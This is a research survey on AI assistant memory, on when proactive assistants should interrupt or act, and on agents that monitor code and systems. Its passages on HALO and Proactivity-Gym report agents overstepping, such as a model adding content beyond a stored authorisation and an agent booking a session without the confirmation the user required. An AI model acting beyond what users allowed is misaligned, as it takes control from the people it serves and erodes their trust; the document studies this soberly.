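A memory can be accurate but irrelevant to the current conversation. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* warns that someone who spends an hour finding a caterer for one meeting probably does not want sandwich platters suggested in every new chat. OpenAI's tests cover three abilities, but ignoring irrelevant memories is not one of them.

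Yang and colleagues trained a model on its individual memory edits instead of only on its final answers, because those answers can be correct despite a bad edit if no question has tested it yet. The model proposes several alternative edits to the same memory. A second model scores each one on whether it keeps the important new information, preserves valid old entries and adds only what the evidence supports. Training then favours the highest-scoring edit over the lowest. The method reduced omission by 40.1%, corruption by 79.1% and hallucination by 50.0% compared with the best existing system for each type of error.

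The checking model receives the new text, the edits and the entries that those edits touch or retrieve, but not the whole memory. If the manager's notice deadline isn't among those entries, the model could approve a new renewal date while the old deadline stays in memory.

### Errors that build up over many rewrites

A small loss in each run becomes a large one if every run starts from the previous summary. If each nightly rewrite kept a random 98% of the details, about 36% would remain after fifty nights (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts a worse result, in which errors grow faster than the number of rewrites because a stored mistake also affects which records the model retrieves for its next summary. If the system can go back to the original records, the paper predicts that the error will stay roughly flat. It adds that widely used memory benchmarks, such as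 LoCoMo and LongMemEval, do not track a memory through many rewrites.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents repeatedly rewrite their memory, though the memory held lessons from past tasks, not facts about a person. They used 19 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without a memory. The researchers then had it update a memory of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After repeated rounds, it solved only 54% of the puzzles. When each update covered all the puzzles together, it still solved every one after 50 rounds, so the damage came from rewriting the memory after each puzzle, not just from rewriting it often.

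The researchers repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles, all of which the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass through the material and 38.5% after ten. The first pass lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and each later pass lowered it by an average of 1.8. The total loss was large, but it did not accelerate as *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts.

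In a further test, Zhang and colleagues let agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. The agents ran on newer models at their highest reasoning settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

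Memory helped all four at first, but only Claude Sonnet 5 was still better off with it at the end.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The models grouped tasks that had little in common, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted their lessons too closely to near-identical examples. A personal assistant could easily make the second mistake. If the manager asks for short answers while she is travelling, the assistant might later record only that she prefers short answers.

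One proposed remedy is to keep the original records and consolidate only when there is a good reason. Agents that could choose whether to consolidate mostly kept raw records, and they were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. Switching consolidation off worked just as well, but raw records grow without limit.

Yang and colleagues' results are more favourable to consolidation. On seven sets of tasks, their system averaged 66.3, against 58.8 for a model working directly from the long source text. That system was trained specifically to edit memory, while Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose models, which may explain much of the difference between the two groups' results. Anthropic's dreams are partly in line with the cautious advice, since they go back to transcripts and preserve the old store.

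### What users can see, correct and delete

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describe quite different controls. These are the main controls for individual users in late 2026, though some depend on the plan or region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| See | A summary that may omit details, and "Sources" below some answers | A list of all saved topics, each of which the user can open |
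| Correct | Type a correction or highlight the mistake in the summary | Edit the topic or ask for a change in a chat |
| Stop using | "Don't mention this again", which leaves the source in place | Pause memory, or turn it off for one chat |
| Delete | Individual items, or the whole summary | Individual topics, or all memory |
| After deleting a chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Memories from that chat remain |

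Removing a single fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. The user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, then look for it in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Deleting the whole summary turns memory off but leaves past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Users can also go back to the old list of saved memories where that option is available, which matters to people who used its entries like fixed settings. One of them complained in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer".

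Claude's list is easier to check, but deleting a conversation does not remove what Claude has already saved from it. Syracuse's advice to delete the catering chat would therefore no longer be enough. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even on request. An experimental feature imports memories from other assistants, which could make memory less of a reason to stay with one provider. An employer can turn memory off for all employees. Existing entries remain, but employees cannot view or delete them until the employer turns memory back on.

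Both companies let users keep memories of different parts of their lives separate. Claude can use what it learns in a project outside that project unless the user turns this off. ChatGPT has a "project-only" setting that stops memories from passing into or out of a project, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that users have been able to apply it to existing projects since 14 August.

Developers get a fuller history than ordinary users. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that links each memory to the agent and session it came from, and developers can restore an earlier version of a memory. If an agent stored the wrong renewal date, its developer could find the session where this happened and undo the change.

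## Deciding whether to interrupt, suggest or act

An unused private note about the printer contract wastes only tokens. But a message takes the office manager's attention, and an action on her behalf may take an hour to reverse. Before doing either, the assistant needs a way to judge whether its finding is worth the interruption or the risk.

### The break-even probability

Researchers still start from a rule that Horvitz (1999) set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*: a system should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of being wrong. The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the system either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, V the value of help that was needed, and C the cost of help that was not, both measured against staying silent. Acting is worthwhile on average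 when

pV > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + C) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (V + C)

Suppose a reminder about the notice deadline saves the manager three minutes if she needs it and takes one minute to read if she doesn't. Then p* = 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so the assistant should send the reminder if the probability p that she needs it is above 0.25. At p = 0.4, she probably doesn't need it, but sending it still saves her an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 minutes.

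Suppose an assistant orders printer toner without being asked. If the user wanted it, the order saves her three minutes, but if she didn't, she spends an hour cancelling it and arranging the return. Ordering saves time on average only if the probability that she wants the toner is above 60/63, or about 0.95. At a probability of 0.9, she loses 3.3 minutes on average.

The threshold also changes with circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, and that a lack of help does more harm when she is in a hurry. The figures below are illustrative and in minutes.

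| Situation | V | C | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder at a quiet moment | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same reminder while she is presenting to a client | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| The same reminder on the last day for giving notice | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unrequested purchase | 3 | 60 | 0.95 |

The formula deals only with usefulness. Whether the manager has allowed the assistant to buy anything is a separate matter.

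### Asking first

An assistant can often ask before it acts. Asking is usually worth a little less than acting if the user wants the help, but it does much less damage if she doesn't. Horvitz showed that this creates two thresholds for the probability that she wants the help. The assistant should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act without asking only above the upper one.

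In the toner example, suppose the manager takes half a minute to read and answer a question. Asking then saves her 2.5 minutes if she wants the toner and wastes 0.5 if she doesn't, so it is better than staying silent once p exceeds 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Ordering without asking saves her another half minute if she wants the toner but wastes another 59.5 minutes if she doesn't. It is better than asking only when 0.5p > 59.5(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 0.992. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for an unrequested purchase from 0.95 to above 0.99.

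Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or directly set the two probability thresholds separating these responses.

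LookOut also had ways to make a wrong guess less disruptive. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

LookOut had one narrow job, but a general assistant can help in hundreds of ways, each with its own V and C. Recent designs often leave these quantities unspecified. *Time and Space* (2026) describes a personal agent that sends a reminder only if the matter is unresolved, its deadline falls within a set window, and the expected value exceeds the cost of interrupting. With a two-week window, the agent could send the reminder about the printers from 18 March. The paper leaves the developer to work out the value and the cost.

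*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of research on intervention timing, finds two groups of researchers who barely cite each other. Those working between 1999 and 2017 modelled the downsides of interruption rigorously, but their assistants couldn't do much. Those working since 2024 have had capable assistants but have accounted for the downsides only piecemeal, such as with a penalty for false alarms or computing time.

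### PRISM's two probabilities

Most current systems estimate p from a record of what the user is doing. Lu, Yang and colleagues released an early test of this ability, ProactiveBench, in 2024. Its test set replays 233 clips of activity from coding, writing and daily life, and at each step the system either proposes a task or stays silent. A judging model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals, scores the results.

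Lu and colleagues' best model had an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines precision, the share of proposals that were acceptable, with recall, the share of needs that the system responded to. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.78%. An agent that made a proposal at every opportunity would score about the same if half its proposals were acceptable, so the 2024 result is little evidence that the model stayed silent when it should have.

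PRISM, released in February 2026, separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that they would accept it. A programmer whose tests are failing may need help but refuse it in the middle of a delicate edit. In the notation used above, the system speaks when

p_accept ≥ C / (C + p_need × V)

If need is certain, this is the same as Horvitz's threshold. For the reminder, with V = 3 and C = 1, the required probability of acceptance is 0.25 when need is certain, 0.4 when the probability of need is 0.5, and 0.77 when it is 0.1. The derivation counts an offer as a false alarm only if the user rejects it, so an unnecessary offer that the user accepts out of politeness carries no penalty.

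The model first makes a quick estimate of both probabilities. If the estimated probability of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons at greater length before it decides. This happened in about 11% of cases in the tests. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of proposals that were unwanted.

| Method | False alarms | F1 | Tokens | 95% of decisions finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
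| Quick pass only | 28.9% | 83.1% | 510 | 176 ms |
| Longer reasoning every time | 24.8% | 86.8% | 693 | 312 ms |
| Second look near the threshold | 21.2% | 88.2% | 541 | 196 ms |

The second look saves computation compared with reasoning at length every time, but it is less clear why it should also be more accurate. Widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered F1 to 85.4%, and on a test of this size some of these differences may be due to chance.

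In the main comparison, PRISM cut the false-alarm rate from the 2024 model's 50.2% to 22.9% and raised F1 from 66.47% to 86.61%. Part of the improvement comes from a newer base model. PRISM's base model, Qwen3-8B, already had a false-alarm rate of 26.7% without the extra training, although it missed about a quarter of the cases where help was needed. PRISM's F1 was 3.3 points higher than the 83.28% scored by DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that produced its training examples. The lead was 2.8 points when people did the judging.

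The threshold formula also needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Even after Fu and colleagues corrected PRISM's estimates, the estimates were still wrong by an average of 12 percentage points for need and 7 for acceptance. That may be good enough for a reminder with a threshold of 0.25, but an assistant deciding on a purchase has to tell 0.95 from 0.90. In a version of PRISM without the special training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 worked better than one that varied with estimated need.

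The paper also contains an algebraic error. When Fu and colleagues rewrite their rule as odds, they invert the cost ratio, and an appendix gives the resulting formula as the one in their code. Under that formula, greater need makes the system *less* willing to speak. For the reminder, the threshold would rise from 0.23 when need is unlikely (0.1) to 0.75 when it is certain. The reported results may therefore not test the rule that the paper derives.

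### Whether the trigger needs a language model

An assistant that watches continuously has to make this decision all day. The demonstration program that Lu and colleagues released checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and each check calls a language model even if the assistant then stays silent. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests handing the decision to a much smaller model.

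The software turns the user's activity into a graph. Each event, such as an edit or a page visit, is a point linked to the events before and after it and to the files, programs and websites involved. Two edits to the same file an hour apart are therefore connected, whereas a language model reading a log would have to infer the connection from the text. The small model uses this graph to estimate the probability that help is warranted and to rank the most relevant files and pages. If the probability reaches 0.5, the software calls a language model to write the suggestion.

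The table compares this with three language-model triggers. AUC is the chance that a trigger ranks a random moment that required help above a random moment that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | AUC | Time per event, server | Time per event, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms | 14 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B answering yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Qwen3-8B answering yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
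| Qwen3-0.6B writing a full suggestion | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |

At 240 checks an hour, the graph model uses 21 seconds of server time over an eight-hour day, while the slowest trigger uses more than two hours.

Adding the graph model raised F1 for all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues used to write suggestions, by an average of 16.7 points. On this benchmark, the graph model's ranked list of files and pages mattered more than its timing. When the researchers kept the list but had the language model write a suggestion at every event, average F1 fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the list with random items, it fell by 8.6 points.

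The answer to the question in the paper's title seems to be no, at least for a first filter. The separate language-model triggers had at most 8 billion parameters, but the researchers also let each of the 14 writers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decide when to speak. The graph model did better than the writers by an average of 12.7 points. Still, with an AUC of 0.738, it makes many mistakes, and its probabilities were off by an average of 33 percentage points. It also applies the same cutoff of 0.5 to every kind of help. A system that could make purchases would need a second step to weigh V and C.

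### Real activity and human verdicts

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built *ProAgentBench*, released in February, from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. Their software took a screenshot every second and divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot. A model is given the previous five minutes and must predict whether the user needs help at that moment, which the benchmark equates with turning to a chatbot. As examples of users not needing help, the researchers chose moments that looked similar to those when users did, so a model could not succeed just by detecting that the user was away from the desk.

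DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model without special training, was right 64.4% of the time on a test where guessing would be right about half the time. Giving models a structured record of each user's habits raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%. Training on real examples helped more. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 57.3% to 74.0% with 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of synthetic ones.

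Opening a chatbot is a convenient sign that someone needs help, but it misses needs the person doesn't know about. The office manager would never have asked about a renewal date that she did not know had changed. Someone who does consult a chatbot may also prefer to choose when to get help.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) had people judge the help itself. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 400 scenarios about 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet and stored files, and reviewers audited every scenario. Ten models could look things up before choosing whether to do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. They accepted 72.88% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 69.75% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 30.38% from the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B.

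Of the rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far. This shows that these models have trouble holding back when they should, but not how often assistants overstep in daily life, because the scenarios deliberately include moments when it is too early to help.

The value of restraint is clearest in a comparison of two Gemini models at 623 identical moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had 5.9 points more accepted interventions but 20.7 points fewer accepted silences, so its overall score was 14.8 points lower. Of two Qwen models, however, the one that intervened more did better, and the other often stayed silent when it should have helped.

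Some responses that came at the right time were also rejected. Among these, 53% of the alerts offered too little help, and 76% of the executed actions went too far. In one family scenario, the stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator marked as excessive.

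Looking things up before sending an alert seems to help. Annotators accepted 59.0% of alerts when the model had read stored records or files, and 40.8% otherwise. The gap shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared alerts at the same moment and adjusted for differences between models. For the printers, an assistant that reads the contract before writing to the manager can give her the right deadline, or find that it has no reason to write.

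### Good work at the wrong time or depth

The shopping and language-class scenarios described earlier come from Proactivity-Gym, a simulation that Oh and colleagues released in September 2026. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. A language model plays the user, and the agent's actions one day affect what happens the next. The researchers tested 23 configurations, combining nine models with the agent programs OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex.

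The evaluation had separate scores for the quality, timing and depth of the work. The timing score is the share of cases in which the agent put urgent work first and deferred work that competed with it. The depth score is how often the agent's choice to prepare, suggest or execute matched that user's preference. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.1 out of 100 for quality, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for depth. Every other model scored below 20% for timing and between 39% and 51% for depth.

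The quality of an agent's work was only weakly correlated with whether it acted at the right time (r = 0.31) or to the right depth (r = 0.34), accounting for about a tenth of the variation in each. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to the highest setting improved its work score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its depth score levelled off. Switching the software that ran Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its timing score by 21.1% but lowered its depth score by 3.8%.

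Oh and colleagues also showed scenarios to 30 students and professionals and asked them to rate their trust in the agent out of five. In some scenarios the agent overstepped once. In one, it booked the language student's review session correctly but without the confirmation he had insisted on. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after an overstep and rose by only 1.27 when the agent went back to respecting the user's wishes. When the agent behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again, trust was 4.43 at the start and 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the last intervention as appropriate.

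C is larger than the time it takes to undo a mistake, because if the office manager loses confidence after one unwanted order, she may ignore the next reminder even if she needs it.

The same participants were much more willing to accept help that could wait. They accepted 26.7% of correct offers that competed with a task in progress, and 97.8% of offers of work done overnight, even if it needed correction in the morning. When immediate help required only ten minutes of review and did not compete for resources or threaten a deadline, 64.4% still preferred to have it later. Horvitz's basic formula compares acting now with staying silent, but an assistant can also save its message for a better moment. In their general account of proactive services, Tang and colleagues treat waiting as a separate option that has value because more evidence may arrive.

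### Studies of assistants in use

Programmers' tools provide some of the few results from real work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unprompted suggestions about code quality to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days and received 229 suggestions. They engaged with 52% of suggestions made just after a commit, when a developer records a finished set of changes, and dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, for example after they had declined an edit by the AI. Developers took 45.4 seconds on average to interpret a well-timed unprompted suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had asked for. This difference may overstate the time saved, because people may ask for help mainly with harder problems.

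A short delay before showing a code suggestion can make developers much more likely to accept it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports a three-stage deployment in which developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared immediately, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their behaviour. If an unwanted suggestion takes five seconds to dismiss and a good one saves a minute, suggestions save time on average only when developers accept more than 5/65, or about 8%, of them. Under those assumptions, the immediate suggestions waste time and the delayed ones save it. The stages ran one after another, without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

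Presentation can also lower C. *Jarvis* (2026) tested an agent that joins spoken meetings. Participants gave it an average rating of 4.70 for "not intrusive" when it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission, compared with 3.57 when it simply spoke. But everyone tried the hand-raising version second, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants found suggestions unintrusive if they appeared at the side of the screen and faded away. They judged timing more by whether a suggestion fitted what they were trying to do at that moment than by which event had triggered it. A fixed rule such as "after every commit" can therefore only approximate good timing.

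In a group, an interruption takes everyone's time. Suppose a comment wastes a minute for each of six people if nobody needs it, but saves the group three minutes in total if somebody does. C is then six minutes instead of one, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.67. Earlier tests of group conversation usually assumed one correct moment to speak, often in an invented conversation. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) varies only when the same contribution arrives, and compares the timing with the participants' judgments.

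### What simulated users and small samples cannot show

Simulated users are useful for finding obvious mistakes cheaply. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), GPT-5-mini plays a user who can accept a proposal, reject it, or ignore it and look for more information. It accepted 72.1% of proposals from Anthropic's Claude and rejected 7.8%. In most or all of the remaining fifth, it looked for more information first, for example by reading the rest of an email after seeing only the opening words. The researchers take this as a sign that the proposal came too early, which counting only acceptances and rejections would not show.

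A simulated user is a poor guide to when people need help. ProAgentBench took the times of real events and had a language model decide at which of them it would consult an AI. It then compared how clustered the model's and real users' consultations were, on a scale where 0 is random timing and 1 is extreme clustering. Real users scored 0.787 and the model 0.166. An assistant tuned on the model's steadier pattern would be badly prepared for someone who needs help ten times in an hour and then not again for days.

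Simulations are also unreliable for measuring trust. In Proactivity-Gym, language models acting as judges gave Claude Opus 5 high scores for being understandable (4.72 out of 5) and competent (4.60), although it chose the user's preferred depth only about half the time. Their trust ratings correlated with the quality of the work much more strongly (r = 0.70) than the human study would suggest. An agent trained to satisfy such judges might learn that overstepping is fine as long as the work is good.

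Studies with people avoid that problem, but they have been small and short. The 30 participants in Oh and colleagues' study were all familiar with language models, and they read about an imaginary week with an agent instead of using one. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), which tested an assistant that relies on sensors, 18 of the 20 participants had never used a proactive assistant. Their ratings are first impressions, and people may grow annoyed by reminders they liked at first. HALO has many more judgments, but only one annotator judged each response and the annotators had similar backgrounds, so it provides little evidence of how much people disagree about the same piece of help.

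The more expensive a mistake would be, the more accurate an assistant needs to be, and the larger the sample needed to confirm that accuracy. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unrequested purchase in twenty is unwanted, a researcher would need to see 59 in a row without a mistake. Confirming the threshold of 0.992, which applies when the assistant could have asked first, would take about 360 in a row. No published study of proactive assistants comes close to observing that many real purchases.

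Tang and colleagues argue that the next step is to measure what an intervention adds compared with silence, because predicting the right moment more accurately does not prove that anyone benefits. An points to mobile health, where researchers already do this by randomising whether an app sends a prompt at a given moment and then measuring a validated short-term outcome. An exercise app could randomly withhold half its prompts and compare how far people walk in the next half hour with and without one. A general assistant has no such agreed outcome, because the measure would have to put minutes saved, annoyance and a missed contract deadline on one scale. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalises interruptions, but has so far tested its scoring only on prepared labels covering 131.5 hours.

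## Agents that watch for changes in code and computer systems

A standing monitor has to guess less than a general assistant about what its user wants to hear, because the person who sets it up names the source to watch and the kind of change that matters. Companies use such agents to look for security flaws in new code and to investigate outages. In both jobs, people can usually check later whether the agent was right.

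### From a rule to a repair

Someone first has to define what to watch. In a worked example from Microsoft, a fixed rule checks every minute whether a website's health score has averaged below 100 over the past five minutes. This check costs little because it needs no language model, and nothing else runs while the site is healthy. If the average falls below 100, an alert starts Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating outages, which reads the site's settings and two hours of traffic and error records to look for a cause.

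One failure can set off dozens of alerts, and investigating each of them would waste money. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent that links duplicate tickets to the main investigation instead of investigating them separately. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that also removes duplicates and limits the budget for investigations. The system sends the engineer on duty a Slack message with the likely cause near the top and the evidence below. A collapsed section shows how complete the evidence is, so the engineer can check whether the agent overlooked a source.

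The agent may just send an alert, or it may also propose or apply a fix, depending on what its owner allows. An assistant that watches an inbox for emails from a printer vendor works the same way.

### Events and repeated checks

A monitor can wait for the source to send a notice of a change, or it can check repeatedly. If it checks every T minutes, it finds a lasting fault after T/2 minutes on average. It may miss a short one, because a fault that lasts d minutes, with d less than T, has a d/T chance of coinciding with a check. Checking every ten minutes catches a two-minute fault one time in five. More frequent checks catch more faults but use more tokens if a model does them. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes a compromise in which the interval between checks varies.

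An event trigger has almost no delay and catches even short failures, but only if the source sends an event. A backup that never ran may send nothing, and only a regular check will detect that the backup is missing. Many systems therefore combine event triggers with regular checks. In Microsoft's example, the agent responds to an event produced by a rule that runs every minute. Because the rule averages over five minutes, it can also detect a drop that ended between two checks.

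Many websites send no notification when something changes, so an agent has to keep checking them. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a share-trading site, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. In 38 of the 100 tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches $500. In 42, it must also act, for example by opening each chat to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

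The researchers gave GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, one of two tools for waiting. The first paused the agent for as many seconds as the model chose, and then the model looked at the page again. With the second, ordinary software, which is cheaper to run than the model, compared the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and called the model only if the text had changed. The costs and reaction times below are medians for tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

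| Tool | Success, 10 minutes | Success, 40 minutes | Cost per task | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then the model looks | 68% | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |
| Text comparison first | 75% | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |

The filter cut the cost by 90% and added 16 seconds of delay. Without it, the model usually paused for only five or ten seconds, if at all, and sometimes it correctly reported that it had found no message of the kind the user wanted, then stopped watching. These early stops explain most of the difference in the ten-minute test, where the model succeeded in 95% of the tasks with no event when it had the filter and 70% when it didn't.

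The filter was slightly more likely to miss an event. It also did worse on the ten-minute tasks that required action, succeeding 50% of the time against 60%, perhaps because comparing the text of a page cannot reveal an attachment inside an unopened chat.

Most conditions in SentinelBench stay true once they become true, so SentinelBench does not measure how often agents miss brief events because they check too infrequently. Most of the conditions are also objective, such as whether a code project has reached 2,000 stars. A request to report any urgent bug would be harder.

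### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor runs 10,000 checks, five of which involve a real fault. It detects 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. It will raise about 5 true alarms (0.99 × 5) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,995), so roughly one alert in twenty is real. The share is this low, even though the detector is very accurate by most standards, because checks without a fault are about 2,000 times as common as checks with one.

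Real faults can be rare. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes an agent that scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical flaws, or about 6.6 per 10,000 changes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the agent would also have raised about 12,000 false alarms.

Someone has to read every report these agents produce. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), assessing one security report by hand used to take from 5 to 30 minutes or more. At 20 minutes each, 100 false alarms take about 33 hours to check. If the agent finds five real faults along with them, that is nearly seven hours for each real fault. This may be worthwhile for a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, but hardly for a misaligned button.

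After the first check, there are about 5 real alerts for every 100 false ones. A second check multiplies those odds by the share of real faults it lets through, divided by the share of false alarms it lets through. If it lets through 95% of real faults and 5% of false alarms, the odds improve by a factor of 19.

| Second check | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
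| None | 4.95 | 100 | 5% |
| Passes 95% of real, 50% of false | 4.7 | 50 | 9% |
| Passes 95% of real, 5% of false | 4.7 | 5 | 48% |
| Passes 95% of real, 1% of false | 4.7 | 1 | 82% |

The second row shows what might happen if the same model reread the same code and repeated half its mistakes. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as running the program and making it fail, is likely to remove far more false alarms. In each case, the second check wrongly rejects one real fault in twenty, so a company that needs to catch every fault may prefer to read more false alarms.

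### Agents that look for security flaws

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on a second check of this kind. Its security agent began as Aardvark, a private test in 2025, and became Codex Security in March 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a later, larger effort to scan the company's own systems continuously. Agents first marked 37% of the findings as duplicates. They then tried to reproduce flaws in isolated copies of the affected services and succeeded for 19.5% of findings. The false-alarm rate after this step was 0.81%.

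Some of the other 80.5% of findings may still be correct, since some flaws appear only with services or settings that the test copy lacks. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate from before the tests, so the tests' effect is hard to calculate. It says false alarms from Codex Security fell by more than half during the private test, but doesn't give the starting level.

Agents wrote all the patches in the internal effort, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. That rate is reassuring for fixes that reached its systems, but it doesn't measure the share of patches that reviewers accepted, because patches rejected in review are never deployed and so can't be rolled back.

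Google's Big Sleep agent finds flaws in code, and its CodeMender agent repairs them. Both run every 24 hours on all code changes to the Chrome browser. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, including at least one critical flaw. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, and SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the total for the year at over 1,800 by late July. Outside researchers were also sending Google far more reports than before, so these totals do not show how many bugs its agents found.

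Google has not published a false-alarm rate for the daily scans or the share of CodeMender's fixes that developers accept. At CodeMender's launch, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had added 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, but did not say how many it had proposed.

Another approach starts from evidence that is already reliable. *Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash, and the crash itself shows that something is wrong. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google now passes crashes from its free fuzzing service to CodeMender, an agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then tests that the crash is gone and that the program's other functions still work. During the trial phase, a Google engineer also reviews each patch. Kilian and Ingram put the false-alarm rate of fuzzing near zero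 and say the rate is high for scanners that rely only on agents. However, fuzzing finds only flaws that its inputs can trigger.

The best evidence on how accurate agents' findings are before a fix is made comes from a scanning campaign rather than continuous monitoring. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%.

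In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) doubts Anthropic's accuracy figure because the company's public ledger, which he checked in September, showed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn reports. But the ledger also listed 2,096 reports that maintainers had received and not yet confirmed as fixed, and withdrawing a report may well take less time than fixing a flaw. The withdrawals are 9% of the whole ledger, about the share to expect if Anthropic's figure is right, although more could follow. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

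An agent's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a false alarm. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, describes a batch of 45 AI findings on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). Five (11%) were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The change recommended in the wrong one would have created the flaw it described. If every real defect counted as a correct finding, this batch would score 91%.

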